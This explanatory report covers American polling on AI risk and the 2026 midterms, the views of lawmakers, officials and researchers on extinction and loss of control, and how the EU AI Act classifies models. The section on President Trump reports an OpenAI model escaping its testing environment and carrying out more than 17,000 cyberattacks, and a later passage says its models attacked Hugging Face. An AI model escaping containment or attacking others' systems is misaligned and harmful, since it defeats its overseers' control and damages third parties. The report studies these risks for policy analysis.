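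But job losses haven't made AI a top issue either, since the 6% covers everyone who prioritized AI for any reason. People may expect the losses to fall on somebody else. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 70% said AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, and only 10% were very concerned. Voters who worry about jobs may also have named the economy as their top issue, while those who fear extinction have no issue other than AI to name.

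In the AP-NORC poll, where people didn't have to choose between the two concerns, about 8 in 10 called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But "human control" is as vague as the "human oversight" in YouGov's April poll, so the similar ratings don't show that loss of control worries people as much as unemployment does.

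### The 2026 midterms

AI became a real issue in the November 2026 elections, mostly because of data centers, the warehouses of computers that run it. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, according to exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted) cited in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is consistent with the 6% in June, because a voter can have many major factors but only two top issues. Voters may also have come to care more about the issue by November.

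*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

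In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Republican senator Darline Graham after running ads about "Data Center Darline", as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports. Graham had received $4.5 million from AI interests. The race was the biggest general-election bet of the AI industry's super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

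It is harder to show that AI changed many votes. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI, but that means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won had similar records. Republicans in Congress lean toward supporting data centers, so many supporters of data centers would lose in any election that went badly for the party, whatever voters thought of AI.

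The exit polls have the same weakness. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose them, by 69% to 54% in the Annenberg survey that summer, so this pattern would appear even if nobody had changed sides. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Data centers may well have decided some close races, but voters in NBC's exit polls put economic issues first (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

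Votes against data centers are also a poor measure of concern about human extinction. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, compared possible reasons for people's views, including electricity prices, pollution, jobs and growth. The expected effect on the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, although the poll offered only those three reasons. Opposition also rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's February–March and June–July surveys, well before Coxon's resignation.

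Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future, largely about inequality and the political influence of technology billionaires. But a few candidates connected data centers to AI catastrophe. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House nomination in Michigan partly on fears about data centers, responded to the September warnings by calling for a pause on both data centers and AI models. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that even a 5% chance of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon was too great.

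### Why people don't prioritize a danger they call likely

People might answer without thinking much and not really hold the views they report. If so, the same person should often give a different answer a few months later. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys and calculated the correlation between their two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second.

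The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI. By this measure, opinions about AI's impact were about as steady as people's accounts of their own habits. However, some people's habits did change over those months, which lowers the correlation for AI use. The correlation for expected impact also covers about 150 fewer people, probably because it leaves out anyone who answered "not sure", and those people are likely to have the least settled views.

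The Annenberg survey didn't cover extinction, so its figures can't show whether that fear is equally steady. Answers about extinction vary a great deal with the wording of the question, as does support for a halt, but support for more regulation stays between 59% and 74% across the Annenberg, Quinnipiac and Rutgers polls. Americans seem fairly settled in wanting stricter rules and much less settled on how strict those rules should be. Weakly held opinions could therefore explain why few people act on a fear of extinction, but not why so few prioritize regulation.

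People may also think that nothing can be done. In a May 2026 poll, 47% said the government probably would not make sure people use AI properly, and another 20% said it certainly would not, according to CBS News (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lack confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. AP-NORC found that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on the issue. In the Bryson Gillette survey, a majority wanted a pause, but most respondents expected companies to build superhuman AI anyway. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it."

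This pessimism may not be why voters rank AI low among their concerns. People can doubt that Washington will ever bring down prices and still put prices first. To test the explanation, a pollster would have to look at people who think extinction is likely and compare those who believe the government could prevent it with those who don't. If pessimism is the reason, the first group should rank AI much higher.

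The remaining explanation is that voters have more pressing concerns. In one sense this must be true of anyone who leaves AI out of their top two. A possible end of humanity ranks below the cost of living partly because a person who expects disaster in fifty years still has to pay rent this month. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, adds that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. As evidence, he cites the finding that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

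Data centers fit Jain's argument well, because they are the part of AI people can see from their homes. But they are also the part residents can do something about, by attending a hearing or pressing local officials to refuse a permit. Their salience could therefore mean that people ignore distant dangers, or that people ignore dangers they feel powerless to stop. The polls give some reason to doubt that answers about regulation are merely shallow, but they don't show whether distance or hopelessness matters more.

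### What lawmakers stand to gain or lose

Because few voters prioritize AI, a lawmaker can ignore the majority fairly safely. Suppose a senator opposes the Sanders and Casar proposal, and the 6% of voters who prioritize AI divide over it as other voters do. About 4% of the electorate would then have a strong reason to vote against the senator, and 1.5% to vote for the senator. The real effect would be smaller, because most of these people would already have chosen a side for other reasons. It could still decide a close race, but would hardly matter in a safe seat. Republican lawmakers have even less to fear in a general election if their own voters dislike data centers but vote Republican anyway.

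AI companies, by contrast, care a great deal about the issue and can spend millions on it. That would usually give them an advantage over a large but indifferent majority, but the midterms made their money look less useful. Public First, a political group that shares a name with Politico's pollster, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. The group has an interest in saying so, but candidates in 2028 may well hesitate to take the industry's money.

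Voters' indifference also makes it easier for lawmakers to act. Only 8% of Americans say the government has regulated AI too much, so a member of Congress risks little by voting for strict safety rules. Lawmakers gain more politically from restricting data centers, though, because voters have noticed them. Limits on where companies can build might protect a town's water supply and slow the industry a little, but they wouldn't make anyone test a model for dangerous abilities before using it.

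How much voters care about an issue can change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did little to predict how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worries that it would take a crisis to make AI matter that much to voters. Lawmakers often wait for a disaster before they regulate. With unsafe cars or bad banks, they can still prevent the next disaster, but they might not be able to if an AI system permanently escaped human control.

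## What do lawmakers, officials and AI researchers believe?

Few voters choose candidates based on AI policy, so lawmakers are fairly free to follow their own beliefs about it. Only about twenty members of Congress speak publicly as if AI may soon match human abilities, and about two-thirds of those also worry about catastrophe. President Trump calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. Detailed surveys of some national security practitioners and AI researchers provide more information about their views. The typical respondent considers extinction unlikely, though the security practitioners see a substantial chance that people will lose control of AI.

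### Members of Congress

The broadest evidence on Congress comes from a study of every member's public statements about AI. A writer published it in January 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic (narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). One AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for the statements. Another, GPT-4o, scored how concerned each member was about existential risk, how much they focused on competition with China, and how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.

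The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Among the rest, the writer counted roughly 20 who take AGI seriously and named 21. Taking AGI seriously has little to do with party, since those named are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats.

Party has more to do with what these members fear. According to the writer's notes, Sanders and nine of the ten Democrats show at least some concern about catastrophe, compared with four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans and the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin focus mainly on losing an AI race to China. In Congress as a whole, most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, while the most conservative members were more likely to care only about China.

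Some of the worried members are blunt. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally." Don Beyer of Virginia, who enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies, argues that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because "one in a 1000 happens." Sanders has called the science-fiction fear of AI running the world "not quite so outrageous a concept as people may have thought," and has since proposed banning superintelligence.

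The worried Republicans have less in common. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota has warned about misuse, saying that people could use AI to create new pandemics. Nathaniel Moran of Texas wants better oversight of AI that does AI research, which is closer to a concern about loss of control. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri says that "the transhumanist revolution" cannot coexist with Americanism. His objection is as much to changing human nature as to the risk of people dying.

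Some members of Congress see falling behind China as the greatest AI risk. Nancy Mace of South Carolina has said that if the United States falls behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." Members who want the United States to stay ahead can still have misgivings about where AI is heading. Bruce Westerman of Arkansas has said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag."

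Winning the AI race would help protect the United States against a hostile government that uses AI to attack. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because an American system that nobody can shut down is no safer than a Chinese one, and companies in a hurry have less time to discover that a system has a bad goal before it causes harm. A lawmaker who accepts this might still choose to race, believing that somebody will build the system anyway and that American companies would be more careful.

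Public statements are weak evidence of what politicians believe. Members of Congress speak with voters, donors and party leaders in mind, so they may exaggerate or hide their worries. Some of the 151 members without substantial quotes may be frightened but see nothing to gain by saying so. Other members repeat what experts think without quite endorsing it. Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida, for example, said that people who helped create AI consider it an existential threat, and added, "We might want to listen."

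The study's evidence on some members is also thin. The writer rated Dan Crenshaw of Texas as "maybe" concerned because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. A language model produced the scores, and the writer, who checked some of them, called them reasonable but noisy. The study identifies which members have taken a public position, but it doesn't support much beyond that.

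A few months later, members of both parties shared such worries at a roundtable that a congressional subcommittee held on April 16. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes the talk turning toward "the existential", but several of the worries were about everyday uses. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, brought up pornographic images of real people. The worry closest to loss of control came from John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, who feared that AI systems might, on "moral" grounds, prevent American forces from taking lethal action.

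After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, a growing number of lawmakers called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. These calls don't show how many lawmakers expect a catastrophe. A lawmaker may want rules because the risk seems real, because constituents are calling, or because the news is a chance to pass something they already favored.

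An anonymous survey would be better evidence than speeches, but there seems to be no published survey in which members of Congress or their aides estimate the likelihood of extinction from AI. Pollsters have asked people in Washington other questions about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that the polling firm CNCT Capitol Pulse found 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said that AI informs their views on issues, up from 17% a year earlier.

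### President Trump

Trump's position has changed more than his best-known remarks suggest. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, a reporter asked him about controls on AI. "We're looking at controls," he said, but he did not want restrictions to put the country behind China. He also said "we have to be careful in both ways" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

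By September 14, Trump no longer sounded torn. Responding to calls for more government oversight from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. That evening, he told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over."

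In his posts, Trump mostly argued that limits on AI would please China, and he barely disputed that the danger is real. He also wondered when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. The simplest answer is that AI leaders mean what they say, though large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he accepts that something bad could happen.

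David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, expands on the hoax theory. He blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's reaction was a coordinated operation timed to the election, Basu reports. Sacks is right that groups worried about catastrophe spend money to influence the debate, including on surveys. But who funds a warning doesn't show whether it is true, and companies that want fewer rules also spend money to influence the debate.

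Less than two weeks after the posts, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". A safety channel would be pointless if every danger from AI were a hoax, though Trump may have had cyberattacks or military accidents in mind rather than extinction. He has opposed binding rules much more consistently than he has described the risk. In November he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

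### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The only survey of elected American politicians in this section covers city, county and township officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves.

The share of officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect through 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one.

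Hatz and colleagues connect the jump to ChatGPT but say they can't rule out other causes. The extinction debate is one likely candidate, since Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its statement while the second wave was under way or about to begin. However, the specific harms that large majorities of the officials expected were more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%), and extinction does not appear among the study's main findings. Officials who expected AI to be bad for the world through 2100 did not necessarily expect it to end the world.

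These answers are more than three years old, and few of the officials had much reason to study the subject. Just over half felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The survey is most useful for showing how fast politicians' views can change after a visible event.

### National security practitioners

People who work on national security have given the most detailed answers about loss of control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior staff of the National Security Council.

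The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

Some of that spread may come from people imagining different events. An AI system operating outside human control could be an agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers for a few days, or a system that nobody can ever shut down. Anyone who had the milder event in mind could reasonably have answered 75% or higher. Less than a week after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed such an event, in which its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

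The same people gave much lower figures for disaster. While 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, most gave a lower figure, typically 1% to 5%. A majority put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%. Someone who answered 33% for loss of control and 1% for extinction would expect at most about one loss of control in 33 to end in extinction. Most respondents evidently think people would regain control or survive without it.

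Tkeshelashvili and colleagues emphasize another result, that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This result is weaker than it sounds because only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% amounts to about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone surveyed. About nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, for example 1% to 5%, and some of them may have thought the risk slightly below their limit. The other 25 or so clearly think the risk is too high. Of those asked about an acceptable level, 24% said they were too uncertain to name one.

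The institute's own publicity overstated the results too. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili says respondents were "very confident" that AI will escape human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought it probably wouldn't.

When asked to rank the threats that AI poses to national security, 72% of these practitioners put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Disinformation came next, at 51%. The option closest to loss of control was people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems, which 39% put in their top three. This ranking doesn't contradict the 33% figure, because a threat that somebody is already carrying out can deserve more attention this year than one that may arrive within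 ten years.

Of the 42 respondents who answered a set of questions on cybersecurity, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended limits online. Nearly half said regaining control depends entirely on how people set the system up. Among all respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and 39% were skeptical.

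The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished the survey. That is a sensible way to reach officials who rarely answer surveys, but it can't show what officials in general think. Among respondents, 85% work on AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs, and people tend to choose work they think is important. Skeptics may also have been less likely to complete the survey, which 239 of those invited didn't do.

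The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, supported the survey and took part in the project. This is a reason for caution, particularly about which results the publicity emphasized. But a group trying to promote fear of superintelligence would be unlikely to invent the answers on extinction and misuse. Some respondents rejected the whole subject. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence aren't "useful constructs to inform policy", and twenty said the step from AGI to superintelligence would never happen.

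In September, by contrast, Pentagon officials dismissed the extinction warnings as a recurring panic over data centers, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Nearly half of the survey's respondents with government experience had served in the same department. Officials speaking publicly for an administration that opposes regulation have good reason to sound calm, while the survey's respondents were promised confidentiality. The gap could also exist because the two groups were made up of different people.

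### AI researchers

The best-known figures on AI researchers' views come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in the field, run by the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways. In one version, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

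The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Half of the researchers said 5% or less, so the 16% mean is a poor summary of what most of them think. The question also covered more than extinction, since it included a future in which people live on but permanently lose power over their own affairs, and it had no deadline. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

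How respondents are recruited can change the answer far more than the wording does. When people attending a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI answered a slightly adapted version of the question, their median was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. They were a different kind of group, and AI had improved in the two years between the surveys, which may explain some of the gap. But people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried to begin with, and the same bias can appear more subtly in any survey that people choose to answer.

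Researchers still treat the 2023 survey as a benchmark. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared its results with answers from 241 AI models in November 2026. The models' estimate shouldn't count as another expert opinion, since the models learned from what people have written, including a great deal about this subject. In a study MIT published in 2026, 272 international experts ranked AI's risks. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the experts named information and national security among the three sectors most vulnerable over the next five years, but that result doesn't include a probability of extinction.

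In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signers know the technology well and were criticizing the work that pays them, which gives their warning some weight. But only people who agreed with the letter signed it, so it can't show what share of their colleagues agree.

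### Why researchers disagree

Individual experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from nearly zero, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Most were academics, many of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference.

Field found that their beliefs tended to form two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that could become uncontrollable, and they expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups therefore disagree largely about the early steps of the argument for loss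 of control, rather than about how bad the outcome would be.

| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
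| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

The first and third rows add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. It is sensible to hold both views, just as an engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a bridge collapsing and still want bridge builders to think about it.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of the experts said they knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying on and gaining resources would help an AI with almost any goal. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

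The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. The worry could also have come first, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. The few safety researchers in the sample, who are both very familiar with these ideas and very worried, may account for part of the correlation.

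Field also had the experts read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and then answer the same questions again, but their opinions barely changed. If skeptics only lacked the arguments, reading one should have persuaded at least some of them, though a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test. Several gave reasoned objections that don't depend on a misunderstanding. One thought the more pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another complained of people who "extrapolate naively" from a graph.

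About one in ten of the experts Field emailed responded, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Only 27% believed existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, and 42% thought AGI was too distant to worry about. AI has improved so much since the survey that both figures would probably be different today.

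### Experts, officials and the public

Hardly any survey of these groups has used the same question as a poll of the public, so the comparisons below are rough.

| Subject | The public | Officials and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | The Argument, 2026: 27% of voters call it likely | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: most put it below 1% within 50 years. AI Impacts, 2023: median of 5%, including permanent disempowerment |
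| Misuse or AI acting alone | Quinnipiac, 2026: 52% are more concerned about people using AI, 33% about autonomous agents | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: 72% rank misuse by adversaries in their top three threats, 39% gradually handing decisions to AI |
| Speed or safety | Quinnipiac, 2026: 77% want AI development to slow down or stop | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: 32% favor safety, 29% speed and 38% a balance |

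Voters who call extinction likely presumably put the chance above half, far higher than most experts do. But many Americans who are concerned about extinction but don't call it likely might accept the median researcher's 5%, so the public may be closer to the experts than the word "likely" suggests.

Among both the public and the security practitioners, more people worried about others misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. This is the clearest agreement, though the two groups answered differently worded questions a few months apart.

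The practitioners seem less cautious than the public about the speed of AI development, despite their high estimates for loss of control. Part of the gap may come from the answer options, since the practitioners could choose "balanced", an easy answer for anyone who dislikes extremes. They may also be reluctant to slow down unless China does too, because their job is to worry about adversaries and more than half expect AI to make conflict between the United States and China more likely to escalate.

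Republican politicians may have moved away from their voters on the risk of extinction from AI. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to be concerned about AI ending the human race, but most of the members of Congress who raise the danger publicly are Democrats. A Republican member who warns of extinction now contradicts the president, a political risk that poll respondents don't face. Republican members' private views could therefore be closer to those of their voters than the public record suggests.

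## How does the AI Act sort AI by risk, and where do the most capable models fall?

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by what people use them for, and separately sorts general-purpose models by how capable they are. Misuse and loss of control, the dangers that most concern the people surveyed above, appear almost only in the rules for models. Under the Act, a model that could help someone make a pathogen is not "high-risk" unless someone uses it for one of the purposes the Act lists.

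Under the Act, a model is the trained core of a product. It becomes a system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a language model. A company that trains a model and also sells a chatbot built on it has to follow the rules for both models and systems.

### Four tiers of use

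| Tier | Example | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Software that infers employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use it, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 for eight practices, December 2026 for a ninth |
| High-risk systems | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight, registration | December 2, 2027, for listed uses; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
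| Systems with transparency duties | A customer-service chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026, with four more months to mark content from systems already on sale |
| Everything else | A spam filter | Almost none | None |

Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Or it may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The European Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the second.

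A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must do most of its compliance work before the first sale. It must identify and reduce the risks the software poses to people, check that its training data are suitable, and design the software so that a person can oversee it. It must also keep records and give employers instructions. A program in a listed area is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts applications into a common format. Its provider must still document that judgment and register the program.

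Most AI falls outside these rules. When the Commission prepared its 2021 proposal, it estimated that the proposal would impose no duties for 85% of AI systems. Today the Act requires providers of such systems only to help their staff understand AI, a duty that applies to everyone who sells AI or uses it at work.

### Dangerous abilities and the "high-risk" label

The duties for high-risk systems address bias, unpredictable behavior, inaccuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. (Recitals are the explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret its articles, but they don't create duties.) The duties are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A catastrophe would harm health and safety, but the duties apply only if a system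 has a listed use or is part of a listed product.

For example, AI that keeps a power grid running safely is high-risk because Annex III lists safety components of critical infrastructure. A model's ability to help hackers shut down the same grid does not make it high-risk, because nobody offers the model for that purpose.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The Act has no equivalent article for general-purpose models, although people who fear loss of control worry far more about those models than about high-risk systems such as programs that rank job applicants.

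Lawmakers can write rules about what an AI system is able to do. The ninth prohibited practice, which they added in 2026, concerns AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A provider breaks this rule by selling an image generator made for that purpose, or a general one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A rule with the same structure could ban the sale of a chatbot that readily explains how to make a pathogen. The Act has no such ban, and one would be harder to write because an answer about culturing a virus can help a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist.

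The Commission has to review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. A longer list would help if lawmakers had overlooked a dangerous use, but it would do little about a model that escapes during its developer's own tests.

### What counts as systemic risk

Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models by their capabilities, covering any model that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All providers of these models have some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

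Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI ...". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's wide reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model.

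Systemic risk is a broader category than catastrophic risk because its definition doesn't require any particular number of deaths. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would clearly qualify, but so could widespread election disinformation that killed nobody.

Loss of control fits the definition less obviously, because the harm has to be "reasonably foreseeable". A provider who considers the scenario far-fetched might argue that it isn't foreseeable. That argument is hard to win because Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital also covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation.

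The recital's wording is cautious, though. It attributes the concern about control to "international approaches" and does not indicate how likely such a failure is. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect up to an entire city, field of activity or community. Its list of risks is open-ended, so larger disasters can also count, but the list does not mention human extinction.

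A model is capable enough if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with one another and sets no fixed level of danger. Suppose today's best models can help a novice make a pathogen and next year's best are much stronger. A model released next year with today's abilities would be just as useful to the novice but would no longer match the most advanced models.

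### Estimating a model's training compute

Comparing capabilities takes time and judgment, so lawmakers added a shortcut. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common formula gives a rough estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

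Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model, for a total of about six.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

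6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. A model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens is well below it:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24

The smaller model would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. The formula also covers only the main training run, but the total under Recital 111 includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. A model slightly below 10^25 by the formula may therefore be above the threshold.

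A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Under Article 52, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider the model's size, training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, how it performs on tests, and how many people and businesses use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

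The annex also mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission says these factors can be decisive for models that power AI agents. If the 30-billion-parameter model proved able to run long hacking operations by itself, for example, the Commission could designate it despite its modest training.

### One model in two products

If an American company uses 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train a model the size of the largest Llama and sells access to it in Europe, the model is presumed to have systemic risk. The company then takes on the heavier duties, whatever its customers do with the model.

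The company then releases a chatbot built on the model. The chatbot falls in the tier with transparency duties, so the company must tell people they are talking to AI and mark the chatbot's text and images as AI-generated. If testers find that the chatbot gives good advice on making a nerve agent, it stays in that tier, but under the rules for models the provider must address the finding as a possible systemic risk.

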